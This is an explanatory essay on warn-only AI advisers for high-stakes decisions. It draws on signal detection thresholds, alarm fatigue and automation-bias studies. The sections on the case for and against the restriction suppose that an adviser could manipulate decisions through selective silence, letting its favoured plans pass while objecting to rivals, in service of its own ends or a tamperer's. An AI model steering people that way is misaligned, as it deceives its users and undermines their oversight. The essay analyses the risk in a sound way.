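# Should AI advisers in high-stakes decisions be limited to warning against actions?

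## What a warn-only adviser is and why it is proposed

A warn-only adviser is an AI system that can object to an action someone proposes but cannot propose one itself. If it has no objection, it stays silent. Stricter versions can also delay the action until someone else has reviewed it. The idea appeals to people who expect ministers, executives and military planners to rely heavily on AI advice. They fear that these decision-makers will stop forming their own judgements, or that a badly trained system will lead them into a plan they would never have thought of.

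Much existing software recommends actions, which a warn-only rule would prohibit. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s and describes how developers now train them on large volumes of data to produce insights and recommendations.

Suppose a respiratory disease is spreading, and a health minister is about to sign an order sending all 400,000 of the country's courses of an antiviral drug to the capital. Her staff drafted the order from case counts that are now six days old. Since then, a port city in the north has overtaken the capital in cases. An AI adviser has the newer counts, but the rule it works under determines what it may tell her.

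| Form of advice | What the minister sees | What remains for her to do |
|---|---|---|
| Situation alert | "Cases in the northern port have tripled in six days." | Work out whether this bears on the order, and respond |
| Warning | "This order looks like a mistake. It relies on old case counts, and the capital no longer has the most cases." | Sign anyway, or find a better plan herself |
| Hard stop | The same objection, and she cannot issue the order until the chief medical officer releases it | Persuade the officer, or redraft |
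| List of options | "Send everything to the capital; split the stock; wait two days for fresh counts." | Choose |
| Recommendation | "Send 250,000 courses to the northern port and the rest to the capital." | Agree or refuse |

A warn-only adviser may warn and, in the stricter versions, impose the hard stop. The table makes warnings and recommendations look more distinct than they are. A warning that comes with a reason hints at the remedy, and when there are only two options, an objection to one is hard to tell from advice to take the other.

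The minister overrides the adviser when she signs an order despite its warning. A false alarm is a warning about a sound order, and a miss is silence about a flawed one. The number of false alarms and misses depends partly on the base rate, the share of proposed orders that are seriously flawed before anyone gives advice. If her staff rarely send her a bad order, most of the warnings she sees may be false alarms even when the adviser is fairly accurate.

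Most of the time she will get silence, which means only that the adviser raised no objection. It may have checked the order and found nothing, overlooked a flaw, or found a flaw and withheld the warning. Withholding warnings about some actions while objecting to others that are just as flawed is called selective silence. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews research on abstention, in which a system that normally gives advice holds back when its advice would be unhelpful or harmful, whereas a warn-only adviser is normally silent.

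### Warnings and situation alerts

People who build and use these systems tend to call both warnings and situation alerts "alerts", which makes the evidence easy to misread. Hospital software may give a doctor a situation alert that a patient's kidneys are failing, which is a reason to act, or a warning that the drug she has just ordered will damage them, which is a reason to hold off. The consequences of errors also differ, because a doctor who follows a false situation alert treats a patient who did not need it, whereas following a false warning means withholding or delaying a treatment that was fine.

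The word "warning" can be misleading in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) uses it for the most urgent kind of situation alert, which signals a condition that requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response.

The collision-avoidance system TCAS, which airliners carry, gives several forms of advice. The FAA's *Air Carrier Operational Approval and Use of TCAS II* (2013) tells crews to respond to a "traffic advisory" by looking for the other aircraft, and not to leave their assigned clearance on that information alone. When they get a "resolution advisory", they should manoeuvre as indicated at once, unless doing so would endanger the flight or they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. *ACAS Resolution and Traffic Advisories* (2025), from the aviation reference site SKYbrary, separates corrective resolution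 advisories, which advise the pilot to leave the current flight path, from preventive ones, which advise against certain manoeuvres. For instance, an aircraft already at its maximum altitude gets the message "DO NOT DESCEND". This comes close to a warning in the sense used here, though the message can appear even when the pilot had no intention of descending.

The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 shows how much the distinction matters. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the findings of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator. At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency began an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message to the officers on duty. The recording opened and closed with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill". One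 officer said in a written statement that they heard only that sentence and believed a missile was on its way. Investigators could not interview the officer to test this account. The officer picked the template for a live alert. The software asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", the officer clicked "yes", and at 8:07 the alert went out to the whole state. The agency took 38 minutes to issue a correction over the same channels.

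The recording was a false situation alert that pushed the officer to act. The prompt looks like a warning but does not qualify as one, because the software showed the same words for tests and live alerts, so the officer could not tell from it whether this alert was a mistake. A real warning would have given a reason, and reasons were available. The other officers who heard the recording knew that it was an exercise, and US Pacific Command knew that nobody had launched a missile. Afterwards the agency added a hard stop by requiring two credentialed officers to validate every alert and every test.

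### From Socrates to guardian angels

The divine voice that Socrates describes at his trial in Plato's *Apology* (31c) is a famous ancient model of an adviser that only warns. He tells the jury that since childhood it has held him back from things he was about to do, but that it "never urges me forward". The voice kept him out of politics, and he thinks he would otherwise have died long before. After the jury condemns him, he says that the voice, which used to stop him even over small matters, did not oppose him once that day. He takes this as convincing proof that his death is a good thing. The inference holds only if the voice never fails to warn him of something bad, and *'The Divine Sign Did Not Oppose Me'* (Brickhouse and Smith, 2020) treats the passage as a problem in the text.

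Software of this kind dates from the early 1980s. Perry Miller's program ATTENDING criticised the plan an anaesthetist had drawn up before a patient's operation. The abstract of *ATTENDING* contrasts the program with other medical systems, which in effect try to tell a physician what to do. It suggests that doctors may find criticism more acceptable and that criticism may avoid some legal drawbacks. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983), a conference paper, makes the discussion of risks and the trade-offs between them central to the method.

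Researchers came to call such programs critiquing systems, or critics. Hengameh Irandoust surveyed them in *Critiquing systems for decision support* (2006), written for Canada's defence research agency as groundwork for a planned critic of military courses of action. Unlike an ordinary expert system, a critic receives the user's own solution along with the description of the problem. Irandoust describes two kinds. A comparative critic, such as ATTENDING, works out its own solution and reports where the user's differs. An analytical critic checks the user's plan against rules and constraints without producing its own solution, as the kitchen-design program JANUS did when it looked for undesirable arrangements of units.

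This choice matters for a warn-only adviser because a comparative critic already has the recommendation that it may not give, and a user could extract it by submitting one plan after another until the critic stops objecting. Not all early critics were warn-only. Irandoust writes that every critic detects problems and that some also suggest alternatives.

The closest recent proposal is in *Design Sketches* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It describes "guardian angels", software that monitors a person's mail, chat and documents and flags when the person may be about to do something they could seriously regret. Depending on the severity of the problem, the software may do nothing, show a subtle visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning with a detailed analysis. It can also notify a trusted third party. Forethought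 suggests starting with a guard against heated emails, or with a tool for finance firms that want to avoid expensive bad trades. The sketch is not strictly warn-only, since it includes one-click alternatives such as rewriting the message or getting a second pair of eyes on it. The draft rules in Forethought's later note, *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), also let an AI make recommendations when asked. For company leaders, Bryce Engelland's *AI as executive advisor* (2026) instead favours a panel of AI personas that disagree with one another. Proposals to ban an AI from suggesting anything are therefore rarer than calls for an AI that pushes back.

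### The case for the restriction

Supporters argue that a warn-only adviser keeps people thinking for themselves. If it cannot supply a plan, the minister and her staff have to understand the situation well enough to make their own. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) argues that most so-called decision-support tools give doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their judgement and curtail it. Supporters also worry that AI advice affects people's sense of what they know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants were less willing to admit ignorance even when the advice was wrong, and that paying them for accuracy did not restore this willingness to its level without AI.

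Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It produces commission errors, in which people follow the aid when it is wrong, and omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. Supporters expect a warn-only rule to reduce commission errors because the adviser gives no instructions to follow. They can also cite ONCOCIN, a clinical consultation program. According to Irandoust, physicians grew annoyed at having to override its treatment suggestions, and its designers turned it into a critic. The doctor entered a plan first, and the program commented only if that plan seemed significantly different from its own.

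Another argument for warn-only advisers is that they have less power to steer decisions. An adviser that recommends can suggest any action to the minister, including one that serves its own ends or those of someone who has tampered with it. A warn-only adviser can only try to rule out plans that people have already thought of. It also has no reason to give specific instructions that bypass the user's own judgement, particularly on questions of value. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI systems, lists such directive advice as a pattern to look for.

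Finally, supporters claim that a warn-only adviser's mistakes do less harm. If the adviser wrongly objects to the minister's order, her staff lose an hour rechecking the counts, whereas a wrong recommendation that she follows sends the drug to the wrong city. An adviser may also need to know less to object than to recommend. A spelling checker, in Irandoust's example, finds errors without knowing how to make a sentence.

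### The case against it

The most obvious objection is that the rule withholds useful help. The adviser in the example could work out a good way to divide the 400,000 courses, but the rule forbids it to tell the minister. She may go through several flawed orders while the disease spreads. For decisions that must be made in seconds, aviation regulators chose the opposite rule and told pilots to follow the manoeuvre on the display. The argument that criticism takes less knowledge also has limits. Irandoust cites researchers who considered critics unpromising for complex fields such as medical diagnosis, because good criticism there needs such complex knowledge.

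A warn-only adviser's silence may mislead people. A minister who has received useful warnings for months will probably start to treat silence as approval, much as Socrates did, and her staff may check less carefully because they expect the adviser to catch what they miss. The restriction would then replace errors of commission with errors of omission. Nobody can tell in advance which are worse, and the answer may differ between a hospital and a cabinet office.

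Critics also see a bias towards inaction. The adviser responds only to proposals, so it sends no message when the minister leaves an order in a drawer, even if that is the worst thing she could do. The claim that wrong warnings do little harm holds only if waiting does little harm, which is not the case in a fast epidemic. Hawaii's two-person rule for missile alerts has the same weakness, since it delays true alerts as well as false ones. A developer who expects blame for every missed warning but none for delay also has a reason to make the adviser object too often. Forethought itself expects people to find guardian angels merely annoying until they are highly reliable, and concedes that some will see them as paternalistic.

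The argument about power can also be disputed. An adviser that may only object can still steer decisions by letting its preferred plans pass and objecting to their rivals. Even an honest adviser can shape plans before it objects to anything. In a study that Irandoust describes, designers who worked with a critic learned to check their own work for anything it might object to, and sometimes changed the design beforehand. That may be the kind of reflection that supporters hope for, but it may also mean that officials stop proposing anything the adviser is likely to object to, even when the objection would be wrong.

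## When a warning is worth giving

An adviser that objects too readily wastes people's time and may deter officials from sound plans, while one that rarely objects lets bad orders through. A more accurate adviser makes both mistakes less often, but somebody still has to decide how readily it should object.

Signal detection theory describes this choice. For each order the minister proposes, the adviser estimates p, the probability that the order is seriously flawed, and warns her if p is above some threshold. Flawed orders tend to get higher estimates than sound ones, but the estimates overlap because some flawed orders look fine and some sound ones look odd. With a lower threshold, the adviser therefore catches more flawed orders but also gives more false alarms. At a given threshold, the adviser's sensitivity is the share of flawed orders it warns about, and its specificity is the share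 of sound orders it does not warn about.

Suppose the minister proposes 1,000 orders, of which 20 are seriously flawed, and the adviser has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Flawed orders | Sound orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Silence | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 warnings are right, or about 25%. Silence is more reliable, since about 0.4% of the orders that pass without a warning are flawed, compared with 2% of all orders. But a fifth of the flawed orders still get through.

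Now suppose that serious flaws are much rarer, occurring in only 10 of 10,000 orders. The same adviser catches 8 of them and raises about 500 false alarms, so under 2% of its warnings are right. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) make this point about cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate. Stefan Axelsson described the same problem in software that detects computer break-ins, and two decades later *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes it as a main cause of alert fatigue.

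False alarms also add up when an adviser checks very often. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to detect road hazards hidden from view. With a limit of one false positive per hundred time windows, the system still raised 58 false alarms per hour of safe driving, a figure extrapolated from about six alarms in six minutes of recordings. Forethought's guardian angels, which would read all of a person's mail, would have the same problem. With 95% specificity, a guardian angel would raise three false alarms a day for someone who sends 60 harmless emails.

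### The threshold formula

Whether it is worth giving a warning that is right one time in four depends on the stakes. Assume for now that the minister drops every order the adviser warns against. Let L be what this saves if the order was flawed, and C what it costs if the order was sound. The expected value of the warning is then

p × L − (1 − p) × C

which is positive when p is greater than C / (C + L). If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%, and the adviser should object even to an order that is 98% likely to be sound.

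The formula is well known in medicine, where it gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer and writes it as 1 / (1 + B/H). B, the net benefit of treating a sick patient, corresponds to L, and H, the net harm of treating a healthy one, corresponds to C. Doctors have not used the model much, partly because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they apply. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that this gap arises partly because people value benefits and harms differently, and they add a term for this. A minister may likewise consider a day's delay far more harmful than her medical officers do. A developer who fixes the threshold in advance makes that judgement for everyone who uses the adviser.

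The simple formula leaves out the time the minister spends reading a warning and the possibility that she will override it. Let a be the value of the attention each warning takes, and h the chance that she acts on it. The threshold rises to (C + a/h) / (C + L). If L is 99 times C and a is a tenth of C, the threshold is 1.1% when she acts on every warning and 2% when she acts on one in ten.

If she can tell correct warnings from false alarms, the adviser can warn more often. If she acts on 90% of correct warnings but only 20% of false alarms, and the costs stay the same, the threshold for warning falls to about 0.3%. This is a good argument for requiring the adviser to give reasons, since her staff can quickly check an objection such as "it relies on old case counts".

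OpenAI applies nearly the same formula to an automated reviewer that comments on proposed changes to computer code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want the expected benefit of a comment to exceed the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. They let the reviewer miss somewhat more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because they thought programmers would bypass a noisy tool. They made the opposite choice for automated checks that only help to train other models. Programmers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that its objections are right far more often than those of the adviser in the example, though a programmer may also change code that was fine.

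### Second looks and hard stops

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what happens after it. Suppose that a flawed order does as much harm as losing 100 hours of staff time. If a warning leads to a second look, we can assume for simplicity that the look takes one hour and always reveals whether the order is flawed. C is then 1 hour and L is 99, so the threshold is 1%. A hard stop delays the order for days while someone else reviews it, which does as much harm as losing 40 hours of staff time, whether or not the order is flawed. C is then 40 hours and L is 60, so the threshold is 40%.

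The next table applies these costs to the 1,000 orders with 20 flaws. It compares three settings of the same adviser, under the standard assumption that its scores for flawed and sound orders follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Setting (sensitivity / specificity) | Correct warnings | False alarms | Misses | Net hours saved with second looks | Net hours saved with hard stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
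| Slow to warn (56% / 99%) | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1,079 | 260 |
| Middle (80% / 95%) | 16 | 49 | 4 | 1,535 | −1,000 |
| Quick to warn (95% / 80%) | 19 | 196 | 1 | 1,685 | −6,700 |

Second looks work best at the setting where 91% of the warnings are wrong, out of the three settings compared. With hard stops, only the slow setting is better than having no adviser, and about half of its warnings are right. When flaws are as rare as 10 in 10,000, second looks at the middle setting still save about 290 hours, but hard stops lose about 19,500.

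Second looks would be worthwhile in the first case even without an adviser. Since 2% of the orders are flawed and the threshold is 1%, checking all 1,000 would save a net 1,000 hours. The adviser saves another 535 at the middle setting because staff can skip the check on 931 sound orders, though they also skip it on four flawed ones. Much of the adviser's value therefore comes from people relying on the absence of a warning. When flaws are rare, checking everything would lose about 9,000 hours, so only a selective check is worthwhile.

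An adviser can also use both responses. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor withholds treatment when disease is unlikely, treats at once when it is very likely, and tests in between. In *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (2009), Kohn calculates the thresholds by comparing the expected loss from each option, including losses from the test's errors.

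The same method works for the minister's orders. Suppose, more realistically, that a second look finds only half of all flaws. The expected loss is then 100p hours if the adviser lets an order pass, 1 + 50p hours if a warning prompts a second look, and 40 hours if the adviser imposes a hard stop. The adviser should stay silent when p is below 2%, warn when it is between 2% and 78%, and impose a hard stop only when it is above 78%.

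Some hard stops cause little delay. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system that blocks risky actions by AI coding agents. In more than half of cases, the blocked agent finds an acceptable alternative without asking anyone for help. A health ministry that has to redraft an epidemic plan will usually lose much more time.

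### Why people ignore warnings

The minister can apply the same reasoning to the warnings she receives. If checking an order takes her staff eight hours instead of one, it is worthwhile only when the order has more than an 8% chance of being flawed. She should check when 25% of warnings are right, but she can reasonably sign without checking when under 2% are, even though she will occasionally sign a flawed order. Doctors who override most of the drug warnings they see may be making a similar calculation.

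Computer security teams face this problem every day, though their alerts are about situations rather than actions. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites research in which analysts "rationally learn to ignore" types of alert that usually have a harmless local explanation. It also cites the security company Vectra AI, which says teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% false.

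Designers often prefer more alarms than users do. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most alarms are then false, and operators may lose trust in the system.

People may also stop responding to warnings because there are too many of them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who receives an algorithm's risk predictions. In one version, the judge has limited capacity to respond, so the number of high-risk predictions matters even if they are all correct. In another, the judge sees how cases turn out and loses trust after errors. A minister with a warn-only adviser would get lopsided feedback of this kind. If she drops an order after a warning, she may never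 find out whether it was flawed. If she overrides the warning and things go well, the adviser looks wrong, even if she was lucky.

False alarms can make people respond less to later alarms, including true ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that operators often respond slowly or not at all to detectors whose warnings are rarely right. If the effect is real, each false alarm incurs a loss of C now and also lowers h for future warnings, so the adviser's threshold should be higher than the simple formula implies. In the table, the quick setting saves 150 hours more than the middle one with second looks, but it would lose this lead if the extra false alarms led staff to skip a tenth of the checks.

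Laboratory experiments do find a cry-wolf effect. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fee or risk losing 100 tokens. In one version the fee was 75 tokens and the average chance of a loss was 50%, so a player without a forecast did best to take the risk. Players without a forecast paid in only 22% of the rounds where paying was the better choice, compared with 62% for players who received plain advice to pay and 88% for those who instead saw the probability of a loss.

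As forecasts proved wrong, players became less likely to follow any that pointed away from their default choice, and the decline was steeper with plain advice. They did not become less likely to follow forecasts that supported the default. This is a problem for a warn-only adviser, which always advises people to reconsider what they were about to do. However, Bolton and Katok counted every wrong forecast as a false alarm, including those that failed to predict a loss, so their result is about errors in general.

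Reducing false alarms does not always improve decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Participants made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved compliance and decisions, which suggests that an adviser should state how confident it is.

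Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false warnings was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But a county's actual share of false warnings did not predict residents' estimates of it, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to lost trust.

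Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between the actual share of tornado warnings that were false and whether people took protective action. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, but the national figure is about 75%.

Air traffic control provides the clearest case without a cry-wolf effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

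A likely explanation is that controllers follow the aircraft on their own screens and can judge an alert within seconds, while a family at home has no comparable way to check a tornado warning. If so, false alarms will do less damage to a warn-only adviser when its users understand the situation well and can quickly check its reasons.

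## How people respond to warnings and to silence

Even an air traffic controller who can judge an alert within seconds has no particular reason to look at the screen when there is no alert. A warn-only rule therefore removes only part of automation bias. A minister would have no bad recommendation to follow, but she could still sign a flawed order because no warning came, or drop a sound one because of a false alarm. Dropping the sound order would be a commission error, just as following a bad recommendation would be.

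### Missed events in a simulated cockpit

The best-known measurement of these errors comes from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid was not completely reliable, but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

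The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time (3.92 out of six), even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Per student, the aid prevented about eleven errors on the events it announced correctly and caused about six new ones. A warn-only rule would prevent roughly four of those six, which came from following wrong instructions, but not the other two, which came from the aid's silence.

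Blind faith in the aid does not explain these errors, since students guessed on average that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today, which interviewed Skitka, reports that her team compares this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Professional pilots make such errors too. In simulated flights described in the same article, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

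Skitka's team next tested remedies with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. The experimenters told one group that it could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and another that it had to. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 in the group told it could check. Requiring students to check, showing them the prompt and having them work in pairs had no significant effect.

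None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. In the published version of this follow-up, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs and people working alone were equally likely to miss events the aid failed to indicate. One plausible reason is that people have something definite to check when the aid gives an instruction, but not when it is silent. If so, the minister may learn to question a warning more easily than the lack of one, and a deputy who gets the same silence may not help much. The second students in the experiment had to work through 75 multiplication problems while they watched the gauges, so their situation was probably similar to a busy deputy's.

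Skitka also asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students, who knew how reliable each source was, usually chose the more reliable one and showed no overall bias towards the computer. Skitka takes this to mean that people make commission errors mainly because they do not look at the other evidence, rather than because they look and discount it. That would favour warnings that show the user the evidence.

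In the flight experiments, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauge readings generally called for doing nothing or something else. Skitka points out that her students may simply have preferred doing something to doing nothing. An adviser that objects to actions pushes people toward doing nothing, so the results may not apply to it.

### Prescriptions with and without alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested an aid much closer to a warn-only adviser. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. For each patient, one drug on the list was clearly dangerous and the others were safe. The software could show an alert after the student entered a prescription. If it did, the student either removed the drug or overrode the alert and gave a reason.

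The software gave no alerts for three patients, and the students knew this. For another three, it warned them only about the dangerous drug. For the last three, it made both possible mistakes, failing to warn about the dangerous drug and warning about a safe one.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Student dropped a safe drug that the study tracked | 7% | 5% | 64% |

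When the software failed to warn them, the students did worse than with no alerts at all. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen. Interruptions and longer lists of drugs made no significant difference.

The false alarms were about as persuasive as the wrong instructions in the flight task. The tasks are too different for the match between 64% and 65% to mean much, but the result is evidence against the idea that people obey an aid only when it urges them to act. Under a warn-only rule, people can therefore still make commission errors by abandoning sound plans, which could leave a patient without a drug she needs. Access to the evidence will not always prevent these errors, since Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people looked at everything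 they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

The figure for missed drugs may overstate the harm done by silence alone, because whenever the software was silent about the dangerous drug, it also gave a false alarm about another. A student who had just dealt with that alarm may have stopped looking because they assumed the software had found the problem.

Even if these figures are taken at face value, students do better with alerts than without as long as the software catches more than about 41% of errors. They miss 8% of the errors it flags and 78% of those it does not, so with the 80% sensitivity of the minister's adviser, they would miss about 22% overall, less than half as many as on their own.

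By this calculation, an aid looks less useful for people who are already good at the task. The unaided students in the flight experiment missed only 3% of the six key events. Even if nobody ever missed an event that the aid announced, it would have to catch about 93% of events to keep omissions from rising above that level. An adviser that helps junior officials could therefore make experienced officials miss more, unless the experienced ones rely on it less.

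### Compliance and reliance

How much people check depends on which mistakes they have seen the system make. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means acting on a warning system's alarm, from reliance, which means relaxing when there is no alarm. The minister complies when she reconsiders an order after a warning. She relies on the adviser when she signs without further checks because it raised no objection.

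Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain how a rational user would behave. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are right, and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are right. For the adviser that checked 1,000 orders, these were about 25% and 99.6%. False alarms lower the positive predictive value, so they should make people slower to act on warnings, while misses lower the negative predictive value and should make people check more when there is no warning. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review experiments that broadly fit this. People monitor the situation more closely after frequent misses, and after frequent false alarms they spend time verifying each alarm before they respond.

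*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested how separate people's responses to warnings and to silence are. In the experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The first group had no aid, and the second had a perfect aid that gave a spoken warning whenever a failure occurred. The third group's aid caught every failure but also gave a warning on 32 of the 40 trials in which nothing was wrong. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of 40 failures.

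Misses did not harm compliance. When the miss-prone aid gave an alarm, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm. False alarms also reduced reliance. Even while the aid was silent, these students tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage overall than misses.

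Students with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, compared with 41% in Skitka's experiment and 78% in the prescribing study. These students learned not to trust the aid's silence, but they knew from the experimenters which kind of mistake to expect, saw dozens of examples, and got a red or green flash on the screen after every trial showing whether they had responded correctly.

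A minister will rarely get such feedback, since a flaw the adviser missed may emerge months later or never. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms affect people more than misses do, in part because they are easier to notice. The minister would then trust the adviser's warnings too little and its silences too much, whatever the true error rates.

Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images, a task modelled on luggage screening. Before each image, a red or green cue indicated whether the digit was there. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no significant effect on how students responded to red ones. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, students gave no weight to the green cues, although 90% of these were right. When 95% of the red cues were right, students did rely on green cues that were 90%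 accurate.

A noisy adviser might therefore protect people from trusting its silence too much. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions a driving-simulator study in which people who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard. But if the minister's staff distrusted the adviser's silence, they would lose the time they save by skipping checks.

It is hard to say whether they would. Only 25% of the adviser's warnings are right, well below the level at which the students stopped relying on green cues. But half of the students' images contained the digit, while 98% of the minister's orders are sound. Almost every order the adviser doesn't warn against will turn out well, so her staff may come to rely on its silence even if they find the warnings tiresome.

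### Omission errors with current AI

Skitka's aid ran on a 486 personal computer and Lyell's alerts were scripted, so neither study tested a current AI system. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure what people overlook when a current system fails to flag it. The most relevant ones come from medical imaging, where the AI marks findings on a scan rather than objecting to a plan.

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding and 76% of those where it wrongly reported one. The 70% does not measure the harm from silence, because some readers would have missed the same findings on their own. Their unaided score was only 68.9% on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy on which guessing gives 50%, and the AI raised it to 90.0%.

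Specialists sometimes catch what the software misses. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a 2025 study of children with brittle bones, lists the cases in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. In 52 of these cases, the radiologists were right and the AI had missed something. The list leaves out misses that most radiologists failed to notice, so it cannot provide an omission rate, but it does show that experts do not always stop looking when an AI flags nothing.

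Other studies focus on cases where the AI reports something that is not there. For instance, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested the effect of false findings on nine readers. Inexperienced readers rated fewer of the scans with false findings as unremarkable (23.3%, down from 63.3%), while very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

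Language models have been studied even less. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, confident text worsens automation bias, but found no studies that had tested this directly. Its clearest estimate comes from an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced readers. A warn-only rule would forbid such suggestions, so the result is better evidence for the rule than about how people would respond to an AI's silence under it.

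### When the system is off

Silence can also mean that the warning system isn't working. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball and calls "out" when it lands outside the court. Players take silence to mean that the ball was in. During a Centre Court match on 6 July, a shot by Sonay Kartal clearly landed past the baseline, but the system made no call. According to AP's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025), someone had switched the system off by accident, and three points had gone by before anyone noticed.

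The umpire stopped play and ordered a replay of the point. Kartal's opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, had been one point from winning the game. She lost the game but won the match. The club's chief executive said that the technology had worked "optimally" and blamed human error. Two officials, one in charge of reviews and one in charge of Hawk-Eye, should have told the umpire that the system was down.

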